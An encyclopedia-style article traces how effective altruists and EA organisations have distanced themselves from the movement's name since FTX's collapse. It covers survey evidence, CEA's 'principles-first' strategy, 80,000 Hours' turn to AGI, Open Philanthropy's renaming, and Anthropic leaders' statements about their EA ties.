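# Distancing from the "effective altruism" label since the collapse of FTX

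## The name "effective altruism" and the first calls to drop it, 2011 to 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources, and the movement of people who pursue it. They compare charities by how much good each dollar does, weigh careers similarly, and concentrate on a few broad problems, chiefly global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, such as those from artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2022 the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have run a fraud at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. Many people and organisations that share EA's ideas have since stopped using its name or use it less, though most of the arguments for doing so predate the scandal.

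### A name for a legal entity

The phrase caught on more or less by accident. In 2011 two young organisations in Oxford wanted an umbrella charity through which they could hire staff. Giving What We Can encourages people to give to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours advises on careers. They also lacked a word for the people they hoped to recruit, and usually used the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder", as William MacAskill, a philosopher who was managing director of Giving What We Can in 2011, recalled in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014).

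The directors gathered suggestions and put about fifteen names to a vote of seventeen people. "Centre for Effective Altruism" clearly beat names such as "Rational Altruist Community", "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". MacAskill dates the vote to 5 December 2011 in that post and to 3 December in a later essay, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He and his colleagues meant the Centre (CEA) to be a legal entity with no public presence, and he thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

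Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" for a charity, and the wider movement took it up without a similar decision. 80,000 Hours put up a page on effective altruism in March 2012, but that month the blogger Jeff Kaufman could still list eight rival names in *A Name for a Movement?*, and he leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". A Facebook group took the name "effective altruism" that November, and in February 2013 Kaufman added a note that the community seemed to have standardised on it. A TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, posted in May 2013, established the name.

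### Doubts before FTX

Helen Toner was already advising people in 2014 not to call themselves "effective altruists". In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, she argued that EA is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has, whereas feminism and libertarianism are answers to questions, so an "effective altruist" doesn't have to believe anything in particular. She also objected that the label sounds boastful. The speaker means that she finds the idea important, but the listener hears that she performs selfless acts and performs them well. Toner thought even the name "effective altruism" was "slightly impudent", since it implies that other altruism is ineffective. She suggested "aspiring effective altruist" and a few other substitutes. A commenter who sometimes used "aspiring effective altruist" with journalists found none of the others catchy enough,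 and worried, correctly, that people would end up saying "effective altruists" anyway.

Another commenter pointed out that Toner's description of EA as a question left out the method that comes with it, which is to count everyone's interests more or less equally, compare all the options, stay humble about the conclusions, and argue from evidence. Toner agreed that she should have included this. James Fodor also disagreed with her description, in a June 2019 reply titled *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question*. Anyone can take up a question without joining anything, but if EA is a body of commitments, a person who holds them all and refuses the label is being a little evasive.

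By 2021, critics of the name worried less that it was rude and more that it deterred recruits. In *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, Jonas Vollmer, who ran the grant-maker EA Funds, wrote that "altruist" sounds like a claim to moral superiority and "effective" sounds like a suggestion that everyone else is ineffective. During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. He also thought the name sounded like a strong identity that combined a moral commitment, a set of ideas and a community. At the 2019 Leaders Forum, which key figures in EA attended, around half of the participants said they did not identify as effective altruists, though they would call themselves feminists, utilitarians or atheists. If the name also put off able students, academics and policymakers, it would limit the movement's growth.

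Vollmer acknowledged that he had only intuition and anecdote to go on, and he asked for proper surveys. He suggested "global priorities community" as a replacement and said he would like to rename EA Funds. One supporter noted that a discussion inside the community leaves out people whom the name has already repelled, a limitation that also applies to every later poll of the membership. But a former employee of CEA's American branch recalled considering "global priorities" in 2015 and rejecting it because he expected it to attract people who wanted power and prestige. He thought it an advantage that "effective altruism" sounded too odd to interest them.

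### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried gave money through the FTX Foundation, which had quickly become a major funder of EA organisations, especially "longtermist" ones (those focused on the far future). He also promoted EA in public, and he became far better known than the movement. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a poll of American adults, found that about one in five claimed to recognise his name, while 12% claimed to know the term "effective altruism" and hardly any of those really did.

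FTX's own token crashed on 7 November 2022, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its customers could not get their deposits back, and EA organisations lost grants they had counted on. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the other large funder in the field, responded on 10 November with *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments for about a month because it now faced many more applicants for less money. He also rejected the idea that fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes. Three days later he added that FTX had very likely "engaged in outrageous, unacceptable fraud" and that he was furious. He directed readers to similar statements by MacAskill and by Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

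Karnofsky kept the label. He wrote of "the version of effective altruism I subscribe to", which he described as being a good citizen while working ambitiously toward a better world. He was defending the principles against Sam Bankman-Fried, who had claimed to act on them.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reports that EA ideas had motivated some of the directors brought the label a second round of bad press, a year after the first.

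### What outsiders thought

Most of the polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. Respondents first pick the terms they know from a list, and those who pick "effective altruism" then have to explain it in their own words. The second step changes the results a great deal. Without it the figures are very unreliable, since 8% of Americans also claim to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

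The collapse of FTX did not make effective altruism noticeably better known. In April 2022, before the collapse, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 people for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and found that 19% claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest check. On 6 October 2023, nearly eleven months after FTX's bankruptcy, 16% claimed to know it, and 3% or 1% passed, depending on the strictness of the check. The organisation published those figures in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a rebuttal of a YouGov poll of 1,000 people that had put familiarity at 22%. The latest round, *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025), surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and put real awareness at 1 to 2%.

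Ben West of CEA (2023) collected the early results in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities found 233 students who had heard of EA, and 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they explained what EA was or where they had first heard of it. Among members of the public who knew of EA, about 99% did not mention FTX. West concluded that the crash had not much affected overall sentiment. One commenter fairly objected that these questions would miss many people whose opinion of EA had dropped, and that asking about concerns directly would have been better.

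The label polls worse among the few people who connect it with FTX. In the 2025 round, 65 to 70% of those who knew of EA felt positive about it and 20 to 28% felt negative. Under the strict test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. In the 2024 poll of 4,890 adults, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was. All nine were negative, and they made up more than half of all the negative responses. The numbers are tiny, and Elsey cautioned against using them to predict what would happen if more of EA's admirers learned about FTX, since some critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal.

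The polls are also weak evidence about the audience Vollmer had in mind. Another commenter asked West about technology workers, machine-learning researchers and academics at leading universities who know of EA but don't belong to it. West knew of no plans to survey them. He had heard that people in policy were unusually spooked by FTX, which he found plausible, though he suspected they overestimated how much outsiders cared.

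### What insiders thought

The movement's own members took the collapse much harder. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, working with CEA, surveyed 1,312 people about the crisis, most of them respondents to its regular community survey. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. This drop is more significant than it sounds, because people who are very unhappy with a community tend to leave it, so answers bunch near the top. Elsey later calculated that, of those who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before the collapse and 4% were more satisfied.

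The answers on trust and on principles came apart:

| Response in December 2022 | Share |
|---|---|
| FTX gave them concerns about EA's central organisations | 58% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| Less likely to associate with EA publicly | 38% |
| Had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders | 31% |
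| FTX gave them concerns about EA's principles or philosophy | 25% |

So more people wanted to distance themselves publicly than had come to doubt the ideas, and a year later some had done so. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) reported on 398 people who answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Of these, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had permanently stopped.

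Satisfaction had not recovered either. It averaged 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 that the researchers had measured just after FTX collapsed, and 41% agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum. But FTX was no longer the main complaint. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named it as very important and 4% named the OpenAI board affair, while 22% objected to how the community ranked causes. The sample is small, and these figures probably understate the retreat from EA because anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to be included.

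### The argument over a new name

*Thoughts on EA Rebranding*, a forum post of January 2023, repeated the old complaint about the name after FTX's collapse. It observed that even before the collapse, the Financial Times wrote respectfully about Melinda Gates and slightingly about EA, although the two were trying to do similar things. It blamed the name in part, for implying that all other givers are doing it wrong, and proposed "Cause Agnostic Altruism" instead. Commenters criticized that phrase, and some doubted that the name explained the difference. They argued that Gates gives her own money to popular causes and doesn't need to recruit anyone, while EA would still have its young membership, its ties to Silicon Valley and its worries about human extinction under any name.

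The collapse of FTX gave the reformers a second argument, that the name now reminded people of a fraud. Their third was that single ideas are easier to explain than a philosophy that contains them all. For example, someone who wants safer AI can say so without explaining the rest of the philosophy.

Rethink Priorities tested some of this in pilot studies published in November 2024. It showed about 2,100 American adults either a bare term, a description without the term, or both. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" did well as bare terms. "Effective altruism" did less well, apparently because many people didn't know what it meant and stayed neutral, and a description improved its rating. In a separate study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions attached. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and "global catastrophic risk reduction" slightly better than effective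 altruism, which they rated about the same as action on climate change. "Longtermism" came last in both studies. The studies were small and could detect only large differences. They lend some support to talking about single causes, but very little to the belief that the words "effective altruism" disgust people.

Some objections to a new name were practical. Several commenters on the rebranding post thought it was too late to change the name, and that January 2023 was the worst possible time to do it. They argued that journalists would find the connection immediately, and that being called "the movement that changed its name to get away from FTX" would be worse than being called EA.

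Another objection is that changing the name can be dishonest. A group that changes its name but keeps its ideas, funders and members makes it harder for newcomers to learn where the ideas came from and what else has happened among the people who hold them. This objection seems right when a group changes its name to hide that history, but it is much weaker when an organisation is open about its former name. Given how the movement got its name, there is also little reason to keep it out of loyalty.

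One objection to a new name is that concern for reputation may have been part of what went wrong. A movement that guards its image has a motive to keep quiet about a famous donor, and changing its name would be another way of guarding its image. Karnofsky's March 2023 disclosure fits this explanation only loosely. In 2018 he had heard accusations that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled. They made him "vaguely nervous", and he talked to some people in private, but he did not think his concerns were strong enough to make a public attack fair. His reasons concerned evidence and fairness, and he did not mention EA's image. His account alone cannot establish how many others kept quiet, or why.

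On present evidence, the general public does not dislike the name "effective altruism" much, rarely connects it with FTX, and slightly prefers to hear about one cause. Surveys could also show whether the name turns away gifted people, but they would need a sample of those people, which the published polls did not have. Polls cannot settle whether changing the name would be honest, or whether fear for the movement's image kept anyone silent about FTX.

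### Four kinds of distancing

"Distancing" from EA can mean several things that are easily confused. A person may refuse the label, as half of the 2019 Leaders Forum did; some now call themselves "EA-adjacent". An organisation may remove the words from its name, as Vollmer wished to do with EA Funds and as CEA later declined to do. It may also narrow its mission to a single cause, such as AI safety, which leaves it with less use for a label that covers all the causes. Finally, a person or an organisation may stop believing that people should use evidence and reasoning to decide where to put their money and careers. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the 31% who stopped saying "EA" in the winter of 2023 were still promoting its ideas.

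## How the main organisations repositioned, 2024 to 2026

In the three years after FTX collapsed, three central EA organisations reconsidered their purpose and reached different conclusions. CEA kept its name and its commitment to several causes. 80,000 Hours also kept its name, but directed most of its new effort towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Open Philanthropy kept its mission but changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Only CEA gave EA's reputation as a reason for its decisions.

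### Principles before causes

Zach Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. The board had been open to other directions, so it wasn't obvious that CEA would keep promoting EA as a whole. That August, Robinson announced that it would, in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site that CEA runs. He called the policy "principles-first", meaning that CEA would promote a way of thinking about how to help others ahead of any one cause. He wrote that EA was not AI safety, longtermism or effective giving.

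He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring about numbers, so that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already thinks. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they live nearby or resemble us, which often means helping people in poor countries, animals and future generations. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that people have to set priorities because time and money are limited.

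Robinson argued that a community built on principles can change its mind. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 42% of respondents had switched to a different cause since joining. Robinson himself once considered AI safety a delusion of privileged technology workers, and a friend spent years trying to interest him in it without success. He then joined Open Philanthropy because he liked its approach to charity, worked on global health and farm animals, and changed his mind about AI safety after many hours of talking with people who shared his values. He also thought that a community devoted only to making AI safe would cope badly with other problems that new technology might bring, such as digital minds that can feel.

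The organisers of EA Global, CEA's main conference, consider how well applicants understand and act on effective altruism's principles, so someone with an unusual cause can get in by making a good case for it. CEA also funds and advises hundreds of local groups whose members favour different causes, and its forum moderators don't accept or reject posts based on cause.

At the EA Global conferences of 2023, a third of the main-stage content dealt with matters common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% covered existential risk (threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future), 21% global health and development, and 15% animal welfare. In 2024 CEA devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. In November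 2026 he told the news agency AFP that AI safety got the most emphasis, but that global health had for years received much more money (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

One criticism of the policy is that it only renames cause neutrality, the old idea that people should choose a cause by how much good they can do there rather than by prior attachment. A commenter called Arepo complained that CEA had stated the same principles for years, and that they didn't show what it would do next. Robinson, who had already written that he planned no big changes, replied that the principles define the community CEA wants, while its methods can vary.

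This criticism is too generous to CEA, because CEA's emphasis depends only partly on a neutral comparison of causes. Most of its money came from a team at Open Philanthropy that works mainly on risks from new technology, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animals. CEA also defers somewhat to senior people in EA organisations, and he saw that this could become circular. Organisers could cite a survey of the movement's leaders to justify more attention to existential risk, then invite more people who work on it to the next leaders' meeting. One commenter compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets 80% of its money from cardiologists and steers its students towards cardiology. Such a centre may do good work, but it shouldn't claim to speak for medicine. Robinson acknowledged the constraint and wanted a wider range of funders.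 On his own figures, "principles-first" describes CEA's admissions policy better than its conference programme.

Robinson explained in a footnote that he left integrity off the list because he thought it extremely important but less distinctive of EA, since many other communities would embrace it too. Arepo wanted to add transparency as well. Robinson answered that transparency is a means, not an end. It is highly valuable for GiveWell, which evaluates charities and needs donors to trust the results, but possibly harmful in private political negotiations. The list is a reasonable account of what sets EA apart. But CEA also uses it to choose conference guests and build a community, and someone can know all four principles without having integrity, as was probably true of Sam Bankman-Fried, the donor who did the movement most harm.

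Robinson also wrote that he saw the community as CEA's team, not its customers. Another commenter, AGB, objected that most of CEA's programmes are services to the community, and that CEA should change its name if it would not provide them. A former employee replied that the centre is named for effective altruism, not for effective altruists.

### Growth and reputation

On 28 March 2025 Robinson and his chief of staff published a strategy for 2025 and 2026 that ruled out renaming CEA, winding it down, breaking it up or turning it into an AI organisation. CEA would instead practise "stewardship", taking responsibility for the movement's growth, reputation and funding without claiming to own the movement. In the preceding years it had mostly run conferences and a forum and supported groups, and in 2024 it had deliberately put growth aside.

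The two men thought that EA had spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch", and they blamed CEA as well as the rest of the community. They thought the community had spent too little on explaining itself to outsiders and had "let critics define us" by not defending itself. Robinson said that CEA's communications team had been far too small and that he had made important mistakes in hiring for it. The strategy called for "honest and positive messaging" to a wider audience. They also wanted more donors, because many organisations had never learned to raise money from others while they could get it from Open Philanthropy or FTX.

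CEA's spending grew much faster than its staff in the FTX years. Between 2021 and 2023 its annual spending rose from $6.9 million to $25.1 million, while its staff rose from 24 to 34. In 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly by spending less on events, and hired more than 20 people. CEA's unfinished count suggested that the EA movement had shrunk since its FTX-era peak but was still larger than in 2021.

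The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was trying to leave Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that housed several EA projects. In January 2024 it announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it wanted its own legal entities and operations staff. Two years later it was the only project still inside, and it hoped to leave by mid-2026. When a commenter asked why it should bother now that every other project had left, CEA answered that the old structure needed two chief executives, one in each country, and the new one would need only one. The separation was administrative and unrelated to the "effective altruism" label.

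The growth came quickly. Robinson and his chief of staff (2026), in *Building sustainable momentum*, reported that CEA had aimed to increase the number of people using its programmes by 7.5 to 10% in 2025 and had achieved 20 to 25%. Spending was $21.8 million, almost unchanged once they excluded projects that CEA had taken over during the year. Staff rose from 42 to 66, though 13 of the new people had moved across from Effective Ventures and EA Funds. The details are in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, from February 2026, where each group also includes the people in the more committed groups below it:

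| What people did | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took some active step to learn about EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Came back repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Began to act on EA's principles, for example by attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Took a recognisably high-impact job after using CEA's programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

These figures count users of CEA's programmes rather than effective altruists. The largest item in the top row is the 40,208 visitors who looked at three or more pages of CEA's introductory website. Attendance at EA Global, which is better evidence of commitment, rose by 28%. But the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who both read it heavily and wrote on it did not grow. CEA estimated the last row because its data supplier failed in November.

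The work on reputation went worse. CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, after five hires and three departures. Recruiting was harder because the damage to EA's reputation, which the team was meant to repair, made some candidates nervous. Robinson and his chief of staff conceded that their efforts outside the community had not yet produced important results. Opinion of EA seemed to have stabilised, but they did not take credit for that. On 12 November 2026 a job board carried CEA's advertisement for a *Director of Marketing and Communications* (2026), whose first listed duty was to hire and develop the team.

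By then Robinson was telling AFP that "We're on an up right now", pointing to attendance at the New York conference in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's ideas support it. That fits the polls of 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear how much EA's reputation among outsiders needed repair.

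### Trust or brand

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026), a former CEA employee who posts as hbesceli argued that CEA had misread the problem. FTX had happened within EA as well as to it, hbesceli wrote, because many of the movement's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. In hbesceli's view, people were at least partly right to lose trust in EA, and the remedy was to become more trustworthy through better governance, openness and accountability, rather than the better communications that a damaged brand would need. CEA had done some of this, for example by publishing lessons from Effective Ventures, but hbesceli thought it was a much lower priority than growth and publicity.

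The surveys after the collapse support this distinction, because most of the damage was among members, and a publicity campaign aimed at outsiders would not reach them.

hbesceli also thought that managing a brand conflicts with open inquiry. If CEA wants honest and positive messages, what does it do with facts that are true, relevant and not positive? People who care about such facts may leave, and newcomers will get a flattering picture. The pursuit of growth could do similar harm. When hbesceli ran CEA's grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021, CEA judged a group largely by whether its members had landed promising jobs. An organiser who advised a student on careers therefore had a financial reason to prefer some answers, although the student was supposedly asking an open question.

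Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied on 8 June. She agreed that EA should remain a question, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She said CEA needs some measure of whether people act, and that every measure has flaws. She invited evidence of where CEA was harming the community. She discussed only growth and did not answer the arguments about trust and the brand.

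Other commenters raised points she had left out. Félix Dorn, who works in communications, argued that newcomers want to know whether EA can help them do good, and won't listen to a full account of its faults on the first day. Tristan Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who can explain settled results and still encourage questions. When asked whether EA's answers were as certain as cell biology, he compared them instead to economics or conservation biology. But he agreed about FTX, and wished that EA's leaders had shown more accountability.

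CEA publicly reported its failure to hire, its weak results on reputation and its late exit from Effective Ventures, which counts somewhat against the charge that it hides bad news. But it reported these on its own forum, where committed members read them, and hbesceli was more worried about what newcomers see. The point about trust is stronger, because CEA set numerical targets for growth but none for whether members had reason to trust its leaders again.

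### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In the same month as CEA's strategy, 80,000 Hours decided that it could do the most good by quickly directing people to work on the dangers of AGI, a choice that CEA had rejected. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already put it first. Staff now thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the dangers, and there was still time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. 80,000 Hours did not mention FTX or the reputation of EA as a reason for the decision.

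80,000 Hours would keep its old articles and podcasts online, though it might feature those unrelated to AGI less prominently. Its job board would still list other jobs, but more selectively. It set no percentage for AGI's share of new work, but told readers to expect no new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future. It would judge new projects by how much they would help AI go better, so it could still cover subjects where AI adds to the risk, such as biosecurity. It would do little or no research on careers in other causes, and less than before to build the EA community. It made an exception for its general career guide, which it still published as a book.

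On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours answered "Yes!" to the question of whether EA values were still important, and credited the movement's habit of truth-seeking with leading it to check its plans against its forecasts. By August 2026, the version on its own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, was a little less warm. It referred to "our core values", which it said the principles of effective altruism had "deeply informed", and omitted the praise for the movement. The values in the two versions are much the same, and the difference in tone may be entirely due to their different readers.

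A commenter named Rocky made the main objection. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a trusted site where people with different views could find a useful career, and that small new projects could not soon replace it. As a result, fewer people would find their way into EA, or into work on nuclear weapons, pandemics and animals. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep a smaller version of the old service and start the AGI project under another name.

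80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. It accepted that it might lose some of its traditional audience, and that this could even reduce its influence on AI, but argued that a broader approach would miss new audiences and misrepresent what its staff believed. It also denied giving up neutrality, and still called itself "cause-impartial" because it had compared the causes and ranked AI first. That is a fair defence of how it reached the decision, but it doesn't help a visitor who weighs the causes differently and wants up-to-date advice.

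CEA responded to the narrowing by staying broad, and 80,000 Hours named it among the organisations that could continue community building. Robinson had already written that the movement needed both approaches. Dividing the work between the two organisations is sensible, but CEA also leans towards AI, so it is an imperfect substitute.

If AGI arrives later than forecast, people will have passed over other useful careers because of that forecast. 80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet". After January 2026 it changed "AGI by 2030" on its site to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than an even chance. It kept its strategy. A delay of a few years would still leave a case for that strategy and would give new recruits longer to be useful, but it weakens the argument that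 there was no time to keep up advice on anything else.

80,000 Hours narrowed its mission but otherwise distanced itself very little from EA. It also completed its separation from Effective Ventures, and its new boards included CEA's chief operating officer and an Open Philanthropy staff member.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked for one foundation, Good Ventures, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2025 it was also raising money from others, including more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the main reason for the change was that outsiders still confused Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. In the essay announcing the name, Coefficient Giving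 (2025) also wrote of helping more funders increase their impact. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would offer free advice to anyone planning to donate large sums.

Open Philanthropy also had lesser reasons for changing its name. People confused it with better-known organisations, and some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI. The word "Open" no longer fit either. In 2014 it referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. Staff then published notes of nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they stopped as the organisation grew. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", the term for a number that multiplies whatever is next to it. The name also contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient", for cost-effectiveness.

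The EA label is not among these reasons. The old name did not mention EA, and Coefficient Giving announced the change openly, although a funder that hopes to attract many donors has an obvious motive to avoid association with a contested movement. It described its mission as helping others "as much as we can with the resources available to us", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. It still chose causes by their importance, neglect and tractability, and still took animal suffering into account. The name change involved none of the four kinds of distancing unless the silence about EA was deliberate, and the published reasons don't show whether it was.

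## What "EA-adjacent" means, and how Anthropic's leaders describe their ties

People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" share many ideas, friends or funders with effective altruists but don't call themselves effective altruists. A person who uses the phrase may agree with only part of EA, agree with most of it without belonging to the community, or belong in every practical sense but not want strangers to know. Listeners usually can't tell which of these is true, and this ambiguity causes much of the quarrel over the phrase.

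### From neighbouring groups to individuals

Before FTX collapsed, EA Forum users applied the term "EA-adjacent" to neighbouring groups that had their own names and interests. In March 2021 Ryan Carey asked on the forum for a name for the larger ecosystem around EA, and one answer was "the EA-adjacent ecosystem". The forum's wiki entry *Communities adjacent to effective altruism*, last edited in April 2022, lists the rationality, forecasting and progress-studies communities as examples, along with the Fabians as a historical one.

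Individuals were already refusing the label too. In *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?*, Ngo (2021) asked forum users to explain the show of hands at the 2019 Leaders Forum. Jonas Vollmer, who had reported it, added that he hadn't counted the hands and that the true share might have been 30% rather than half. Michelle Hutchinson, who was there, wrote that the most truthful answer to whether she was an effective altruist was clearly "yes", but that saying so felt self-aggrandising. Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that he had distanced himself because people got angry with him if he did anything that might damage the movement's reputation, which left him anxious and short of ideas. He needed at least two years of inner distance to recover, though he stayed active in the community.

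By the spring after FTX's collapse, "EA-adjacent" was a stock joke. On April Fools' Day 2023, Lizka's *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now* (2023) announced that the EA Forum's staff were renaming the site. The staff said that they worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but were "not really members of the EA community", and that they would have credited the people who suggested the change if some of them hadn't preferred to keep their distance. One reader replied that he was "EA-adjacent-adjacent".

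Some people have reasons to say "EA-adjacent" that have little to do with scandal. A development economist wrote on the forum in 2024 that they happily tell other development economists they're an EA, because those economists take it to mean an interest in cost-effectiveness. Strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area would assume it means believing that AI is very dangerous, which the economist doesn't believe. Another forum user, who came to EA well after FTX collapsed, accepts many of its principles but won't use the name in public because they expect people to picture a keen blog reader who works in technology or finance.

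### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in early 2021. He is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, several of the first employees and funders had ties to EA. Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the earliest investors, and Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX. FTX's estate sold most of that stake in March 2024. Perrigo judged that the ties probably went deeper than at rival companies, but that EA's influence had waned as Anthropic grew to more than 500 people.

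The forum user burner2 (2025) gives a longer list of these ties in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. Dario Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and once advised Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, once shared a house with him, is married to Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

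Anthropic also had a formal tie to effective altruism through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and can appoint part of the company's board. burner2 listed three trustees: Zach Robinson, who runs CEA; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity had long received GiveWell's support.

Other items on the list are weaker. Anthropic employs someone to work on the welfare of AI models, and one of its stated values is to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". A company could arrive at either without EA, though both sound like it. The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, which KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) also reports, is a tie to EA only if the money goes to causes that EA favours.

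People have kept moving between the two. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after almost seven years working full-time at the funder, he would help design Claude's character.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

In 2024 a spokesperson told Perrigo that neither of the Amodeis had ever identified as an effective altruist, but that they were "clearly sympathetic to some of the ideas" behind it. Dario Amodei said in the same profile that Anthropic was not "a company that believes a certain set of things" about the dangers of AI, and that the nature of those dangers was an empirical question. His remark was about AI, not EA, but it suggests why he might not want a label that outsiders associate with fixed views about AI.

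When Wired asked about EA again in March 2025, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell, who was formerly married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

burner2 posted the list of ties on 30 March, two days after CEA had complained about EA's "defensive crouch". The title echoed the OpenAI board's stated reason for dismissing Sam Altman. burner2 didn't mind that the Amodeis refused the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak when anyone could look them up. They could have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by EA principles. If they were evasive about this, why trust them when more was at stake?

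One commenter on Daniela Amodei's answer accepted that she no longer identified with the term, if she ever had. But he thought her claim to be "not the expert" had to be a lie, given her marriage, and he pointed out that the institutions her husband had founded were still doing well. He also quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said that both were "excited about effective altruism". Several people thought it was unfair to use a wedding website against someone. Others replied that the public has an interest in the affiliations of people who run a leading AI company.

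An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist gave the most useful defence. He said he knew many colleagues who did too, and he thought EA had influenced the company far more than almost any other large firm, though far less than an EA organisation. He said the two quotations alone gave "a pretty misleading picture" and that he wouldn't have said them, but that journalists look for the most damaging thing a person has ever said, and it's difficult to come out of that well. He also said that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people in EA. Another commenter pointed out that Askell displays her giving pledge prominently on her website, which would be odd if she wanted to hide the connection.

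The statements are more defensible as descriptions of the label than of the ties. Signing a pledge or being excited about an idea doesn't make someone an "effective altruist" if she has never wanted the name, and nothing in the list contradicts the claim that the Amodeis never used it. Askell's remark is also defensible as a description of daily work at a company that sells software. "Not the expert" is less defensible because, though it may be literally true, it suggests that the speaker knows EA only from a distance.

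Daniela Amodei later told another journalist that some people overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation, and that she thinks of EA in roughly that way. This is at least compatible with the record, unlike her earlier answer. Forum users disagreed about how much had changed. One heard a warmer tone, another heard the same position with better public relations, and a third suspected that ridicule after the Wired article had made the earlier position impossible to maintain.

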